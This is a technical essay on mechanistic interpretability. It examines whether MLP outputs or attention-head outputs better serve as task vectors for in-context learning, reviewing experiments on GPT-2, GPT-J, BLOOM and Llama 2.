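*Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) refines this account by describing retrieval as fuzzy, unlike a database in which every key is unique. On this view, an edit leaves the old value in place and adds a new one to counter it.

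*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into interpretable parts. On a test of how well features predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and the autoencoder scored 0.879. The neurons of a model with random weights scored 0.837, so this test isn't very demanding. Ye and colleagues also inspected features by hand and found meaningful ones about equally easily in both.

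The key-value view remains a common working assumption. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) adopts it for model editing, and Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, describe the MLP as working like an associative memory that retrieves information from its weights. The idea that a few neurons contain a fact has much less support. Task vectors don't depend on that idea, because they only require that an MLP can respond to a pattern in the residual stream by adding something that was not in the examples, and nothing in this later work contradicts that.

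### The limit on information

An MLP can't get more information about the examples than its input contains, because its output depends only on the residual stream at its own position. If the examples fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", so that the stream at the arrow is the same for both tasks, the MLP's output is also the same, regardless of how much knowledge of geography its weights store.

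The general form of this is the data processing inequality. With $T$ for the task, $x$ for the MLP's input and $m$ for its output,

$$I(T; m) \le I(T; x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The inequality compares the MLP with its entire input. An MLP's output could still contain more about the task than ten selected heads do, because the MLP reads everything in the stream and the function vector leaves most of it out.

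A representation can also contain information without making it easy to use. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, points out that processing never adds information but can make computations tractable and reduce the impact of noise. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the example of an agent that has to predict the sentiment of an encrypted message. An agent that can compute only linear functions gets very little from the encrypted text. Decrypting the message adds no information in the sense of the inequality, but it makes the prediction much easier. Language models do something similar with ordinary text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that BERT's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence, but are much more useful in practice.

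For a task vector, the blocks after the injection point act as the agent, since they have to use the vector. An MLP's output may well be easier for them to use than raw head outputs. But if the head outputs are injected early enough, the model's own MLPs will redo the processing, as the neuron did in the example with two heads. This fits what Todd and colleagues found, that function vectors work in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect near the end. If MLP task vectors do have an advantage, it should be easiest to see late in the model, when few MLPs remain to process the head outputs.

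Some evidence from image models suggests that MLP outputs make tasks easier to tell apart. *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence* (2026) uses sublayer outputs from a vision transformer to recognize which of eight image tasks an input belongs to. In blocks 6 to 11, the MLP outputs separate the tasks more clearly than the attention outputs do. In the early blocks the attention outputs do better, but even they hardly separate the tasks. These results are only loosely comparable to those for task vectors, because the model can recognize these tasks from the images themselves and doesn't have to infer them from worked examples.

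One theoretical result seems to make MLPs central to in-context learning. Let $a$ be the attention output when the prompt contains only the query, and $a + \delta$ the output when it also contains examples. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by $W_1$. In simplified form,

$$W_1(a + \delta) = \Big(W_1 + \frac{W_1 \delta\, a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\Big)\, a$$

So a rank-one change to the MLP's weights has the same effect as the examples. *Learning without training* (2025) proves an exact result of this kind for standard transformers and suggests that the MLP is a natural place for a model to adapt to its context. But $\delta$ comes from attention, so the weight change expresses in another form what the heads added at that position. As written here, the change also depends on $a$, and therefore on the query. The theorem describes what context does to a model, but it gives no reason to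 think that the MLP's output is the better vector to extract.

In a much simpler setting, the attention output is clearly the task vector. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies small transformers trained on sequences of states, where the task is a table of the probabilities that one state follows another. The outputs of the second attention layer cluster by task, and the MLP that follows infers the task from them to predict the next state. The MLP's output may therefore have more to do with the prediction than with the task.

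### Separating the task from the query

This is a problem in language models too. At the final arrow, the stream contains information about the query as well as the examples, and the MLP reads both. The heads in the function vector attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so their output probably depends less on whether the query is Peru or Kenya. For task $t$ and query $q$, one can split an MLP's output into two parts:

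$$m(t, q) = \bar m_t + r(t, q)$$

Here $\bar m_t$ is the average over queries and $r(t,q)$ is the remainder. Extracting a task vector keeps only the average. This is harmless unless the model needs the remainder to perform the task, in which case the vector will fail.

Suppose an MLP works as a lookup table. When the examples ask for capitals, it adds 4 points to the score of the capital that matches the query: Paris for France, Tokyo for Japan, Lima for Peru and Cairo for Egypt. Averaged over these four queries, its output adds 1 point to each capital. A researcher then injects this average into prompts without examples, where the model already gives the right capital 0.5 points and the other capitals none.

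| Query | Score of the right capital | Best score of another capital | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | 1.0 | right |
| Kenya | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 1.0 | wrong |

The vector would work perfectly in a test on only the original four countries, but it makes the model worse on Kenya because it promotes Paris, Tokyo, Lima and Cairo over Nairobi.

If the average instead covers 200 countries, including Kenya, each capital gets only 0.02 points. Multiplying the vector by 50 gives every capital a full point. Nairobi then scores highest, with 1.5, but only because the model already favored it over other capitals. The vector only makes the model answer with a capital. This may be enough for a good score on capitals, as the vector that Todd and colleagues rebuilt from 100 tokens suggests.

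Such a lookup table is at least possible. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP that gets every stored fact right. Its input is the sum of a subject vector and a relation vector, such as those for Peru and "capital of". The right answer scores 4 and other answers score 1. The number of neurons grows with the number of subjects times the number of answers. Training might produce something quite different, but an MLP of this kind would answer individual questions very well and still be a poor source for a task vector.

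Now suppose an MLP treats all countries almost alike. It writes 2.0 along a direction that causes later blocks to give the capital, plus a small deviation for each country: +0.3 for France, −0.1 for Japan, −0.3 for Peru and +0.1 for Egypt. The deviations cancel, so averaging over the four countries gives a task vector with 2.0 along this direction. If a later component needs at least 1.5 to retrieve the capital of whatever country is in the stream, the vector works for Kenya just as it does for France, even though Kenya wasn't among the extraction queries. There is evidence that MLPs in real language models write nearly constant offsets like this for some tasks.

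Whether an MLP holds a stronger task representation than the heads therefore depends on what the MLP computes. The lookup table and the constant offset are both MLPs with the same formula, and one model could use both, for example one for capitals and the other for past tenses. Studies of heads alone can't settle this. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), for example, examines how Gemma 2 9B infers from examples that it should add one to every sum. It suggests that certain heads may write the "+1" function to the stream for later attention and MLP layers to carry out, but leaves the MLPs to future work.

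### One MLP against one head

Even an MLP that writes a clean offset is hard to compare with an attention head, because the two differ so much in size. A head in GPT-J has a 256-dimensional output, so everything it can write to the residual stream lies in a subspace of at most 256 dimensions. An MLP has thousands of neurons, each with its own value vector, and can in principle write in all 4,096 dimensions of the stream.

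A head's limit of 256 dimensions doesn't necessarily make the MLP's output a better task vector. A task vector is a single point, and a 256-dimensional space can hold a great many of them. The limit matters only if later blocks need a direction outside that space. Combining heads also raises the limit quickly. Ten heads can together reach up to 2,560 dimensions, and the 16 heads of a single block could reach all 4,096.

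In practice, attention outputs use fewer dimensions than that. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that a model needs 39.1% of the dimensions of an attention output, and 95.3% of those of an MLP output, to recover more than 99% of the performance it loses when that output is set to zero. The attention figure is lower partly because the subspaces of different heads overlap.

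More dimensions aren't necessarily better, however. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measured the residual stream's effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which its vectors spread, before and after each sublayer in Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At a bottleneck layer, attention raised the effective rank by an average of 5.4%, while the MLP lowered it by 6.6%. An MLP that compresses the stream might be discarding details about particular words, and leaving those out would be useful in a task vector.

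For some tasks, many small heads are also a poor substitute for one large head. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) describes a kind of nearest-neighbor search that a single full-rank head can approximate to any accuracy. The number of low-rank heads needed grows faster than any polynomial in the input dimension. This result is about searching a context, so it may have little bearing on whether one vector can represent "give the capital".

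The difference in weights is just as large. Geva and colleagues give the standard sizes as $4d^2$ weights for the attention in a layer and $8d^2$ for the MLP, where $d$ is the length of the stream. If 16 heads share the attention weights, one MLP has as many weights as 32 heads. An MLP with twice the AIE of GPT-J's best head could still be a weaker source than ten heads together, so a fair test has to compare units of similar size, such as an MLP and all the heads in a block.

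## MLP outputs that apply a function to new inputs

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (May 2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick moved an MLP's output from one prompt to another, five months before Hendel and colleagues published their task vectors. They recorded what one MLP added to the residual stream while the model recalled the capital of Poland. When they put that vector into an unrelated prompt about China, the model's prediction shifted from "China" to "Beijing". They did most of this work on GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019 that is very small by current standards.

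The title refers to word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single vector. The difference between a capital's vector and its country's vector is roughly the same for many countries, so Athens − Greece + China is close to the vector for Beijing. Merullo and colleagues proposed that language models do something similar, with an MLP producing the vector that is added.

### Reading the stream layer by layer

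To find the right MLP, they first had to see where in the model the capital appears. They decoded the stream after every layer, in the same way that Todd and colleagues later decoded function vectors. With $E$ for the model's output matrix, which has one row per token, the decoded probabilities are

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_\ell)$$

Researchers call this early decoding, or the logit lens.

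Merullo and colleagues gave GPT2-Medium a prompt with one example (the capital of Somalia is Mogadishu) and then asked for the capital of Poland. A second version of the prompt also stated the answer. The table shows the top token decoded from each layer at the last position, with layers numbered from 0. The tokens from the first 12 layers are nonsense.

| Layer | Answer not in the prompt | Answer in the prompt |
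|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16–18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19–23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

When the model has to recall the answer, the residual stream first decodes to "Poland" and later to "Warsaw". The change happens in layer 19, where the stream still decodes to "Poland" after attention adds its output, but to "Warsaw" after the MLP adds its own. Merullo and colleagues describe this as forming an argument and then applying a function to it, like get_capital(Poland). If the prompt already contains the answer, the stream never decodes to "Poland".

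The same crossover appeared in six models, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion), usually about two-thirds of the way through the layers. It also appeared on two other tasks. In one, the model had to put verbs into the past tense. In the other, it had to name the color of an object in a list and capitalize the answer, turning "brown" into "Brown", to match the example answer "Silver".

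Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the decoding on GPT-2 small and found that two attention heads, in layers 9 and 10, copy the country to the last position, and the MLP in layer 10 completes the switch to the capital. They also corrected Merullo and colleagues' description of a final stage, saturation, in which the model has reached the answer and stops updating it. That stage appears only in plots of the answer's rank. The capital keeps its high rank in the last two layers, but its probability drops sharply.

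They also warn that decoding an MLP output by itself can miss its effect, and this warning matters more for task vectors than the other one. When the output of the layer-10 MLP is decoded by itself, the country and the capital both have a probability of about zero. The vector is nearly orthogonal to the output directions of both words, yet adding it to the residual stream moves the capital ahead of the country. Screening MLP outputs by their top decoded tokens would have excluded this one.

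Newer models show the crossover on some tasks but not others. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate results in two-step tasks. When Llama 3 3B gives the Spanish translation of a word's antonym, the English antonym appears first. When it gives the birth year of a film's director, the director never appears, even if the answer is right. *MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar split in Gemma 3 4B, using a newer decoding method. On questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the state appeared before the capital in 92% of cases. For cities outside the United States, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorized a direct link from city to capital.

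### Moving one MLP output into other prompts

Decoding shows that the layer-19 MLP turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", but the update might work only for Poland. To test it on other countries, Merullo and colleagues saved the MLP's output from a single prompt as $o_{\text{city}}$. They did the same for uppercasing and the past tense.

The new prompts were nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The repetition makes "China" the obvious next word and contains no hint that capitals are wanted. During the run, the researchers overwrote the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. The model therefore lost its last six MLPs and got the same vector six times:

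$$h_{23} = h_{17} + \sum_{k=18}^{23} A_k + 6\,o_{\text{city}}$$

where $A_k$ is again the summed output of the heads in layer $k$. Replacing several MLPs at once seemed to be necessary. Overwriting only one raised the capital's rank by about the same amount whichever layer they chose from 18 onward, but didn't bring it to the top.

| Inputs | Rank of right answer before | Rank after | Right answer ranks first | No real effect |
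|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries to capitals | 10 | 3 | 21.3% | 37% |
| US states to capitals | 17 | 4 | – | 20% |
| Uppercasing color words | 5 | – | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense, regular verbs | 7 | 3 | 7.8% (all verbs) | 19% (all verbs) |
| Past tense, irregular verbs | 6 | 3 | – | 22% |

The ranks are approximate and come from averaging reciprocals (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on), which gives the best cases a lot of weight. For capitals, the 21.3% of first places account for most of the average, and the remaining cases average around sixth or seventh. For the past tense, first places contribute little, so the right form must often come second, third or fourth. The vector raises the right form's rank for most verbs, but rarely to first place.

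When the vector has no effect, the country usually remains the model's top prediction. Sometimes the model gives the wrong city instead, as with Armenia, for which it gave Vienna. Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT2-Medium only weakly associates rarely mentioned countries with their capitals. Later work is consistent with this. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that a relation reliably takes a simple linear form once its subjects and objects occur together often enough in the training data, about 2,000 times on average for GPT-J and 1,000 for OLMo 7B. These thresholds are averages over whole relations, so they don't show that Armenia appears too rarely with its capital. Tokenization can also cause failures. Uppercasing works much less well if the capitalized word splits into fragments, as "Purple"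 does into "Pur" and "ple".

In GPT-J, the uppercasing vector worked about as well as in GPT2-Medium, but the effects on capitals and the past tense were only weakly positive. This is some evidence against MLPs as a source of task vectors, because function vectors do well on capitals in GPT-J. However, the procedure depends on choosing the right layers by hand, and Merullo and colleagues did their detailed search on GPT2-Medium. GPT-J's parallel blocks may also change the first layer at which an MLP can act on the copied country.

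Another test used plain questions without examples. Given "What is the capital of Poland?", GPT2-Medium tends to begin a full sentence ("The capital of Poland is Warsaw"), which counts as wrong because the first word isn't the capital. Overwriting layers 19 to 23 with $o_{\text{city}}$ raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%. The question already names the task, so the vector may mostly be changing the format of the answer. The nonsense prompts are better evidence because they don't mention capitals, though the plain questions look more like an ordinary test of a task vector.

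### Where "Beijing" comes from

The vector was recorded in a prompt about Poland, so it can't contain the fact that Beijing is the capital of China. That information has to come from the run into which the researchers insert it. The arithmetic makes this more precise. Let $h'$ be the final stream without the inserted vector. If one ignores normalization and any response from the remaining heads, the score of a token $y$ is

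$$E_y \cdot h' + 6\,E_y \cdot o_{\text{city}}$$

where $E_y$ is the token's row in the output matrix. The second term is the same for every country. It can raise capitals as a group and lower countries as a group, but the preference for Beijing over Warsaw comes entirely from the first term. And that preference is already present. Before the intervention, the right capital ranked around tenth in a vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens. If the association is weak, as it may be for Armenia, a general boost to capitals could easily put Vienna on top.

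Lv and colleagues found direct evidence of such a constant push. They used regression to split each MLP's output into a weighted sum of its inputs plus an intercept, which is the same for every prompt. They then projected the layer-10 MLP's intercept onto the plane spanned by the output directions of a country and its capital. The projected intercept pointed close to the direction from the country to the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projection discards nearly all of the vector and a random direction in a plane would come this close about one time in ten. But GPT-2 large gave a similar result, 0.821. The intercept plays the same role in a real model as the constant offset in the toy example about capitals. *Summing Up the Facts* also finds that MLPs at the last position boost many of the possible answers to a relation at once.

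If the vector only helps select the answer, it should work best when the subject's representation already contains that answer. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) studied a related question in OLMo 3 7B by fitting a linear map for each relation, from the model's internal state for the subject to its answer. The map matched the model's own answer 87.5% of the time for capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers. Across 28 relations, much of this variation could be predicted without using the relations, from what the model was likely to output after "Poland is known for" and similar openings (a rank correlation of 0.74). The success of $o_{\text{city}}$ may therefore depend as much on how GPT2-Medium represents countries as on the vector.

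The vector also may not mean "capital" specifically. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied linear maps fitted to one relation to the subjects of others, and many still worked. For instance, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both extract a general "country of" property. Similarly, $o_{\text{city}}$ might mean something like "the city that goes with this place". The US states are a partial check, because their capitals are often not their best-known cities. The vector raised those capitals from about 17th to fourth on average, but the average doesn't show whether Springfield ranked above Chicago for Illinois.

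### Which relations a fixed vector can handle

Adding the same vector to every input works only for some relations. Suppose that $v$ turns a country into its official language. Argentina and Chile both need to end up at Spanish:

$$x_{\text{Argentina}} + v = y_{\text{Spanish}} = x_{\text{Chile}} + v \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_{\text{Argentina}} = x_{\text{Chile}}$$

The equations don't have to hold exactly, because the model only has to rank Spanish first. But any difference between the two countries' vectors remains after the addition and can lead the model to give different answers.

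Merullo and colleagues decoded six more tasks in GPT2-Medium to see whether the crossover depends on the kind of relation. In the three tasks where several inputs share an answer (country to language, person to nationality, animal to category), the argument never became the top decoded token. The model still scores 71.2% on languages and 73.2% on nationalities after one example, so it must solve those tasks in some other way. Of the three one-to-one tasks, adding "un-" to an adjective and forming the third person of a verb showed the pattern, while noun plurals showed it only sometimes. The evidence that the pattern is restricted to one-to-one tasks comes only from decoding, not from transplants, so an MLP output from a prompt about languages might still transfer.

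The past tense is one-to-one and shows the crossover, yet its vector put the right form first only 7.8% of the time. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, offer a possible reason. They approximated the path from a word's state $s$ in layers 3–9 of GPT-J to the final state $o$ of the related word, either by multiplication or by addition:

$$o \approx W s \qquad\text{or}\qquad o \approx s + b$$

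On 14 relations between word forms, the matrix $W$ alone reproduced the model's answer 90% of the time. The additive versions failed, including one modeled on the work of Merullo and colleagues. Results were similar in Llama 7B, which has sequential blocks. If changing a word's form requires multiplying its representation by a matrix, no single vector added at the end of the model can make that change.

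But uppercasing also changes only a word's form, and it was the most successful of the three transplants. Xia and Kalita's additive step has to cover about 20 layers, whereas $o_{\text{past}}$ acts on a stream that already decodes to the verb. Their result makes the poor past-tense score less surprising but does not fully explain it.

The arithmetic can also work without MLPs. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China on the internal states of Llama 2 7B. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Multiplying the states by the summed weights of 80 attention heads that copy word meanings raised accuracy to 80%. Analogies such as "code" to "coding" needed a different set of heads, which copy exact tokens. One of the heads that Lv and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small can map some countries to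 their capitals with its own weights.

*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can lead a simplified one-layer transformer to answer such questions by adding a task vector, the normalized output of attention, to the query. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (Lee and Vijayan, 2026) reports that in six larger models, the states of answer words are nearly linear combinations of the states of the query and the separator, at least along a few directions. These measurements cover the whole residual stream, so the contribution of the MLPs is unclear. An MLP performs the final step in the GPT-2 experiments, but attention heads could also use the geometry it relies on.

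### Removing the late MLPs

If late MLPs carry out this step, removing them should hurt only the tasks that need it. Merullo and colleagues removed MLPs from the last layer of each model backward and compared abstractive and extractive versions of the same task. In the colored objects task, the versions differ only in whether the example answer is capitalized. If it is "Silver", the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown" (abstractive). If it is "silver", the model can copy "brown" from the list (extractive).

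They removed 24 of BLOOM's 70 MLPs, a total of 39 billion parameters. They report that accuracy fell by 73% on the abstractive version, "down to 1% accuracy", and by 17% on the extractive version. The 73% must be in percentage points, since a relative drop of that size ending at 1% would mean that the intact model had started below 4%. It therefore started at about 74%. The 17% is presumably in points too. The other five models showed the same trend, on capitals as well as on colored objects.

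So the late MLPs are essential for transforming a word and much less important for copying one. This result doesn't show where the model represents the task, because a model that had correctly inferred "capitalize the color" but lost the MLPs that do the capitalizing would fail in the same way. The small drop in performance on extractive tasks isn't evidence against MLPs representing the task either, since the MLPs in the first two-thirds of BLOOM were still in place.

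In a more informative variation, GPT2-Medium got 4.5% of the abstractive color questions right with the top third of its MLPs removed, and 29.5% with the uppercasing vector in their place. The intact model got 41%. One fixed vector, taken from one prompt, can therefore replace most of what these MLPs contribute to this task. Subtracting the vector instead of adding it turns capital letters into lowercase, and accuracy on the same questions fell to zero. No vector could work this way for antonyms, because adding it would have to turn each word in a pair into the other.

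### Applying a function and naming a task

Function vectors work for antonyms. Todd and colleagues write that a function vector "does not directly perform a task" but triggers a procedure in the model, so it has to be inserted early enough for later layers to respond. By contrast, the vectors from GPT2-Medium still work when they are inserted at layer 18 or 19 of 24 and replace every remaining MLP.

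A function vector is therefore more like the name of a task, which the rest of the network looks up and carries out, while an MLP output from layer 19 is more like the task's last step. Both count as task vectors, but the layer 19 output can only act on an argument that attention heads have already brought to the last position. In the nonsense prompts, the repetition ensures that this happens. A function vector can be inserted at an earlier layer, when the model can still retrieve the query.

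The late vector from the Poland prompt often made the model name the new country's capital rather than "Warsaw". This is surprising because a patch at a late layer usually carries over the answer from its source prompt, whereas a patch at a middle layer makes the model compute the answer for the receiving prompt, according to earlier work summarized in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The MLP's output apparently contains much less of the old answer than the full residual stream does, which is a good reason to extract it separately.

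Which kind of vector represents the task more strongly depends on its intended use. A vector that identifies the task works for a wider range of tasks, including antonyms, but only if the network can carry them out. A vector that performs the last step requires less of the network but covers fewer relations. This difference may also have more to do with early versus late layers than with heads versus MLPs. An experiment on layer 19 of 24 can't rule out that an MLP in the first half of a model could produce a vector that identifies the task.

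The success rates don't settle the matter either, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect. The MLP vector succeeded on 21.3% of capitals, and function vectors were much more accurate on the same task. Merullo and colleagues tested GPT2-Medium, which is far smaller than GPT-J, on nonsense prompts and with its last six MLPs disabled. Their vector came from a single prompt. Todd and colleagues used a vector averaged over 100 prompts and left all of GPT-J's MLPs running. They gave GPT-J queries in the usual question format and counted only those it could answer when given examples.

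## Experiments that test attention and MLP outputs within one method

A better test would keep the model, the prompts and the method of injection fixed, and change only the component that supplies the vector. In *Implicit In-Context Learning*, Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. They wanted to replace the examples in a prompt with something that takes less computation to process, and they compared components as one of several checks on their design. In Llama 2 7B, vectors from the MLPs scored 3.3 percentage points higher than vectors from attention.

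### Taking both outputs from the same runs

Unlike the function vector method, this method gives the model only one example per prompt, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: positive". It records the attention output and the MLP output of every layer at the last token, then averages each over all the examples. This gives an average attention output $\bar A_\ell$ and an average MLP output $\bar m_\ell$ for each layer, or 64 vectors for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B.

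To classify a new text without examples, the method blends these averages into the model's own outputs, in every layer and at every token position $t$:

$$h_\ell^{(t)} = h_{\ell-1}^{(t)} + \big(\lambda^a_\ell \bar A_\ell + \beta^a_\ell A_\ell^{(t)}\big) + \big(\lambda^m_\ell \bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell m_\ell^{(t)}\big)$$

The $\lambda$ scalars control how much of the stored average is added, and the $\beta$ scalars rescale what the model computes itself. With every $\lambda$ at 0 and every $\beta$ at 1, the model runs as usual. Training starts with $\lambda$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 1 and adjusts the scalars to make the correct labels more likely, using the same examples that supplied the vectors. Llama 2 7B needs only 128 scalars, which take a minute or two to train.

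Li and colleagues tested nine text classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics, question types and hate speech. They used five examples per class for all but one task and repeated everything with five random seeds. To compare components, they ran the method with only the attention terms, only the MLP terms, and the hidden state (the residual stream after each layer).

| Source of the vectors | Average accuracy | Change from no examples |
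|---|---|---|
| None, no examples | 58.13% | – |
| Hidden state | 56.80% | −1.33 |
| Attention only | 66.97% | +8.84 |
| MLP only | 70.27% | +12.14 |
| Attention and MLP | 75.12% | +16.99 |
| None, examples in the prompt | 76.37% | +18.24 |

The MLP vectors alone recover two-thirds of what examples in the prompt achieve, and the attention vectors alone recover about half. Using both is clearly better than using either alone, so each seems to contribute something the other lacks.

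Li and colleagues suggest that the MLP does better because its output also draws on information stored in its weights. The result is consistent with this explanation, which is the key-value argument again. But the hidden state contains every MLP output up to its layer, and it did worse than no vector. They attribute this to an accumulation effect that makes the scalars harder to train. This is plausible because scalars that multiply the whole stream compound from layer to layer. For example, a factor of 1.05 in each of 32 layers makes the stream almost five times as large.

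Hendel and colleagues' method also uses the hidden state, but overwrites the residual stream with it once, at a single layer. It reached 66.16% on the same nine tasks. Two ways of extracting and inserting the same kind of state therefore differ by more than nine points, nearly three times the 3.3-point gap between attention and MLPs. That smaller gap could easily reflect how well each source suits the method used to compare them.

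### How much do the scalars do by themselves?

The main reason for caution is that the scalar $\beta^m$ presumably still rescales the model's own MLP outputs in the MLP-only version, which would change the model's answers even if $\lambda^m$ were zero. If strengthening the late MLPs' outputs helps with classification, the MLP-only version will do well whatever the stored averages contain. A run with trained scalars and no vector, once for attention and once for the MLPs, would measure this effect, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

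When random noise replaced the stored averages, accuracy fell to 34.61%. This shows that the content of the vectors matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the scalars. Training could have recovered the original 58.13% by setting $\lambda$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 1, but it didn't find that solution.

Another test removed $\beta$ and allowed only positive $\lambda$, so the method only added the vectors. Accuracy with both sources fell to 63.63%, a loss of about two-thirds of the gain. The full method also subtracts the averages in some layers, which this test prevents, so removing rescaling may not account for the whole loss.

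Results on individual tasks suggest that much of the method's performance comes from the training. On a task of classifying sentences as objective or subjective, adding examples to the prompt raises the score only from 51.40% to 52.56%, while the method reaches 73.84% and LoRA fine-tuning on the same examples reaches 70.47%. The method can't have learned to copy in-context learning here, because in-context learning hardly works on this task. Similarly, on a task of labeling random strings, special characters and numbers as A, B and C, the method scores 86.48%, compared with 66.20% for examples in the prompt.

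Rescaling can also do well without any stored vector. In tests by Li and colleagues, IA3, a fine-tuning method that learns to rescale a model's internal activations, averaged 73.00% on the nine tasks. But IA3 trains about 262,000 parameters, so 128 scalars may score much lower.

### What the averages know about the task

Extracting the vectors from examples with random labels barely changed accuracy, but training the scalars on random labels ruined it. Scrambling the words in the examples, or removing formatting words such as "Review:", also lowered accuracy. The vectors therefore seem to convey the kind of text, the format and the possible answers, while the rule that connects texts to labels seems to come mostly from training the scalars or from what the model already knows.

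Averaging makes this result likely. Suppose that a sublayer's output for text $x$ with label $y$ is roughly a sum of two separate parts, $g(x) + k(y)$. The average over $N$ examples is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i g(x_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i k(y_i)$$

If an output is the sum of one term that depends on the text and another that depends on the label, swapping labels among the examples doesn't change its average. The average can reflect which label goes with which text only if part of the output depends on both jointly. MLPs are good at computing such joint terms, so random labels might disturb the MLP averages more than the attention averages. The published test doesn't show whether they do, because it covers only the two together.

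A vector can also raise classification accuracy using information about the labels alone. Li and colleagues score only the listed labels, so making the model answer with one of them doesn't improve accuracy, but correcting a bias between them can. Suppose a model scores "positive" above "negative" by 3 points for good reviews and by 1 point for bad ones. It will label every review positive and get half of them right. A vector that lowers the score for "positive" by 2 points raises accuracy to 100%, although it contains no information about how to tell a good review from a bad one.

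The layer results fit this possibility. Using both attention and MLP outputs, injecting only in the last third of the layers gave 64.03%, about the same as the middle third (64.07%) and much better than the first third (58.18%). Function vectors have almost no effect when injected that late. Vectors that work near the output may be adjusting the label scores directly, and an advantage in doing so might not carry over to tasks such as antonyms or capitals.

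### Is a lead of 3.3 points meaningful?

Li and colleagues give no spread for the attention-only and MLP-only results. For the full method, the standard deviation across seeds ranges from 1.2 to 5.7 points, depending on the task. If the two partial versions vary about as much and the tasks vary independently, each nine-task average has a standard error of roughly half a point. In that case, the choice of examples is unlikely to explain the 3.3-point gap between the averages. But that gap is a total of 30 points over nine tasks, and most of it could come from one or two of them. The objective-or-subjective task alone accounts for 22 points of the full method's total gain.

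The comparison is also between whole sublayers. The attention-only version applies the same scalar to all 32 heads in a layer, whereas Todd, Saglam and their colleagues selected or weighted heads. Li and colleagues suggest that separate scalars for each head could improve the method, so attention outputs could probably score higher than 66.97%. The MLP version is just as coarse, with one scalar for thousands of neurons. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering only the most useful dimensions of an activation works better than steering all of them, so selection might help either version.

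Llama 2 has sequential blocks, so the MLP in each layer can process the injected attention average right away. If these MLPs could recompute everything useful from the attention averages, the attention-only version should have performed about as well as the MLP version. If the MLP version's lead remains after controlling for the scalars, it would suggest that averaging MLP outputs preserves something that averaging attention outputs loses, as in the earlier example of the neuron that no longer fires on averaged inputs.

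The same comparison in a model with parallel blocks, such as GPT-J, would help to test this. Li and colleagues compared components only in Llama 2 7B. The full method does work in GPT-J, where it averages 68.07%, compared with 61.40% without examples and 68.14% with them. In Llama 3 8B, the method and ordinary examples both average about 72.2%. (The paper prints 81.2% and 81.3%, apparently because it divides the totals for nine tasks by eight.)

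### Training separate vectors for attention and MLPs

A different team, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M²IV*, also uses both sublayers, but in models that take images as well as text. Their method trains the vectors from scratch instead of extracting them from the model. Each layer gets one vector for attention and one for the MLP, each with its own trained weight:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \big(A_\ell + \alpha^a_\ell v^a_\ell\big) + \big(m_\ell + \alpha^m_\ell v^m_\ell\big)$$

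During training, one copy of the model receives 16 worked examples and a query. A second copy receives only the query, with the vectors in place. Training adjusts the vectors until the second copy answers correctly and its predictions resemble the first copy's.

The design is based on the idea that attention integrates meaning within and between the examples, and the MLP then filters and condenses the result. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* offers some support for such a division in text models, since attention and MLPs had opposite effects on effective rank in all six combinations of two models and three datasets.

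Li, Cao and colleagues also try to derive the two roles mathematically, with less success. They first prove that attention over the examples and the query together equals a weighted sum of attention over each separately, which is correct. They then claim the same for the MLP, with a proof that treats the MLP as a linear map. An appendix extends the proof to real MLPs by applying the nonlinear function to each part of the sum separately, but this generally doesn't work. Take ReLU and the inputs 2 and −2, each with weight 0.5:

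$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot (-2)) = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-2) = 1$$

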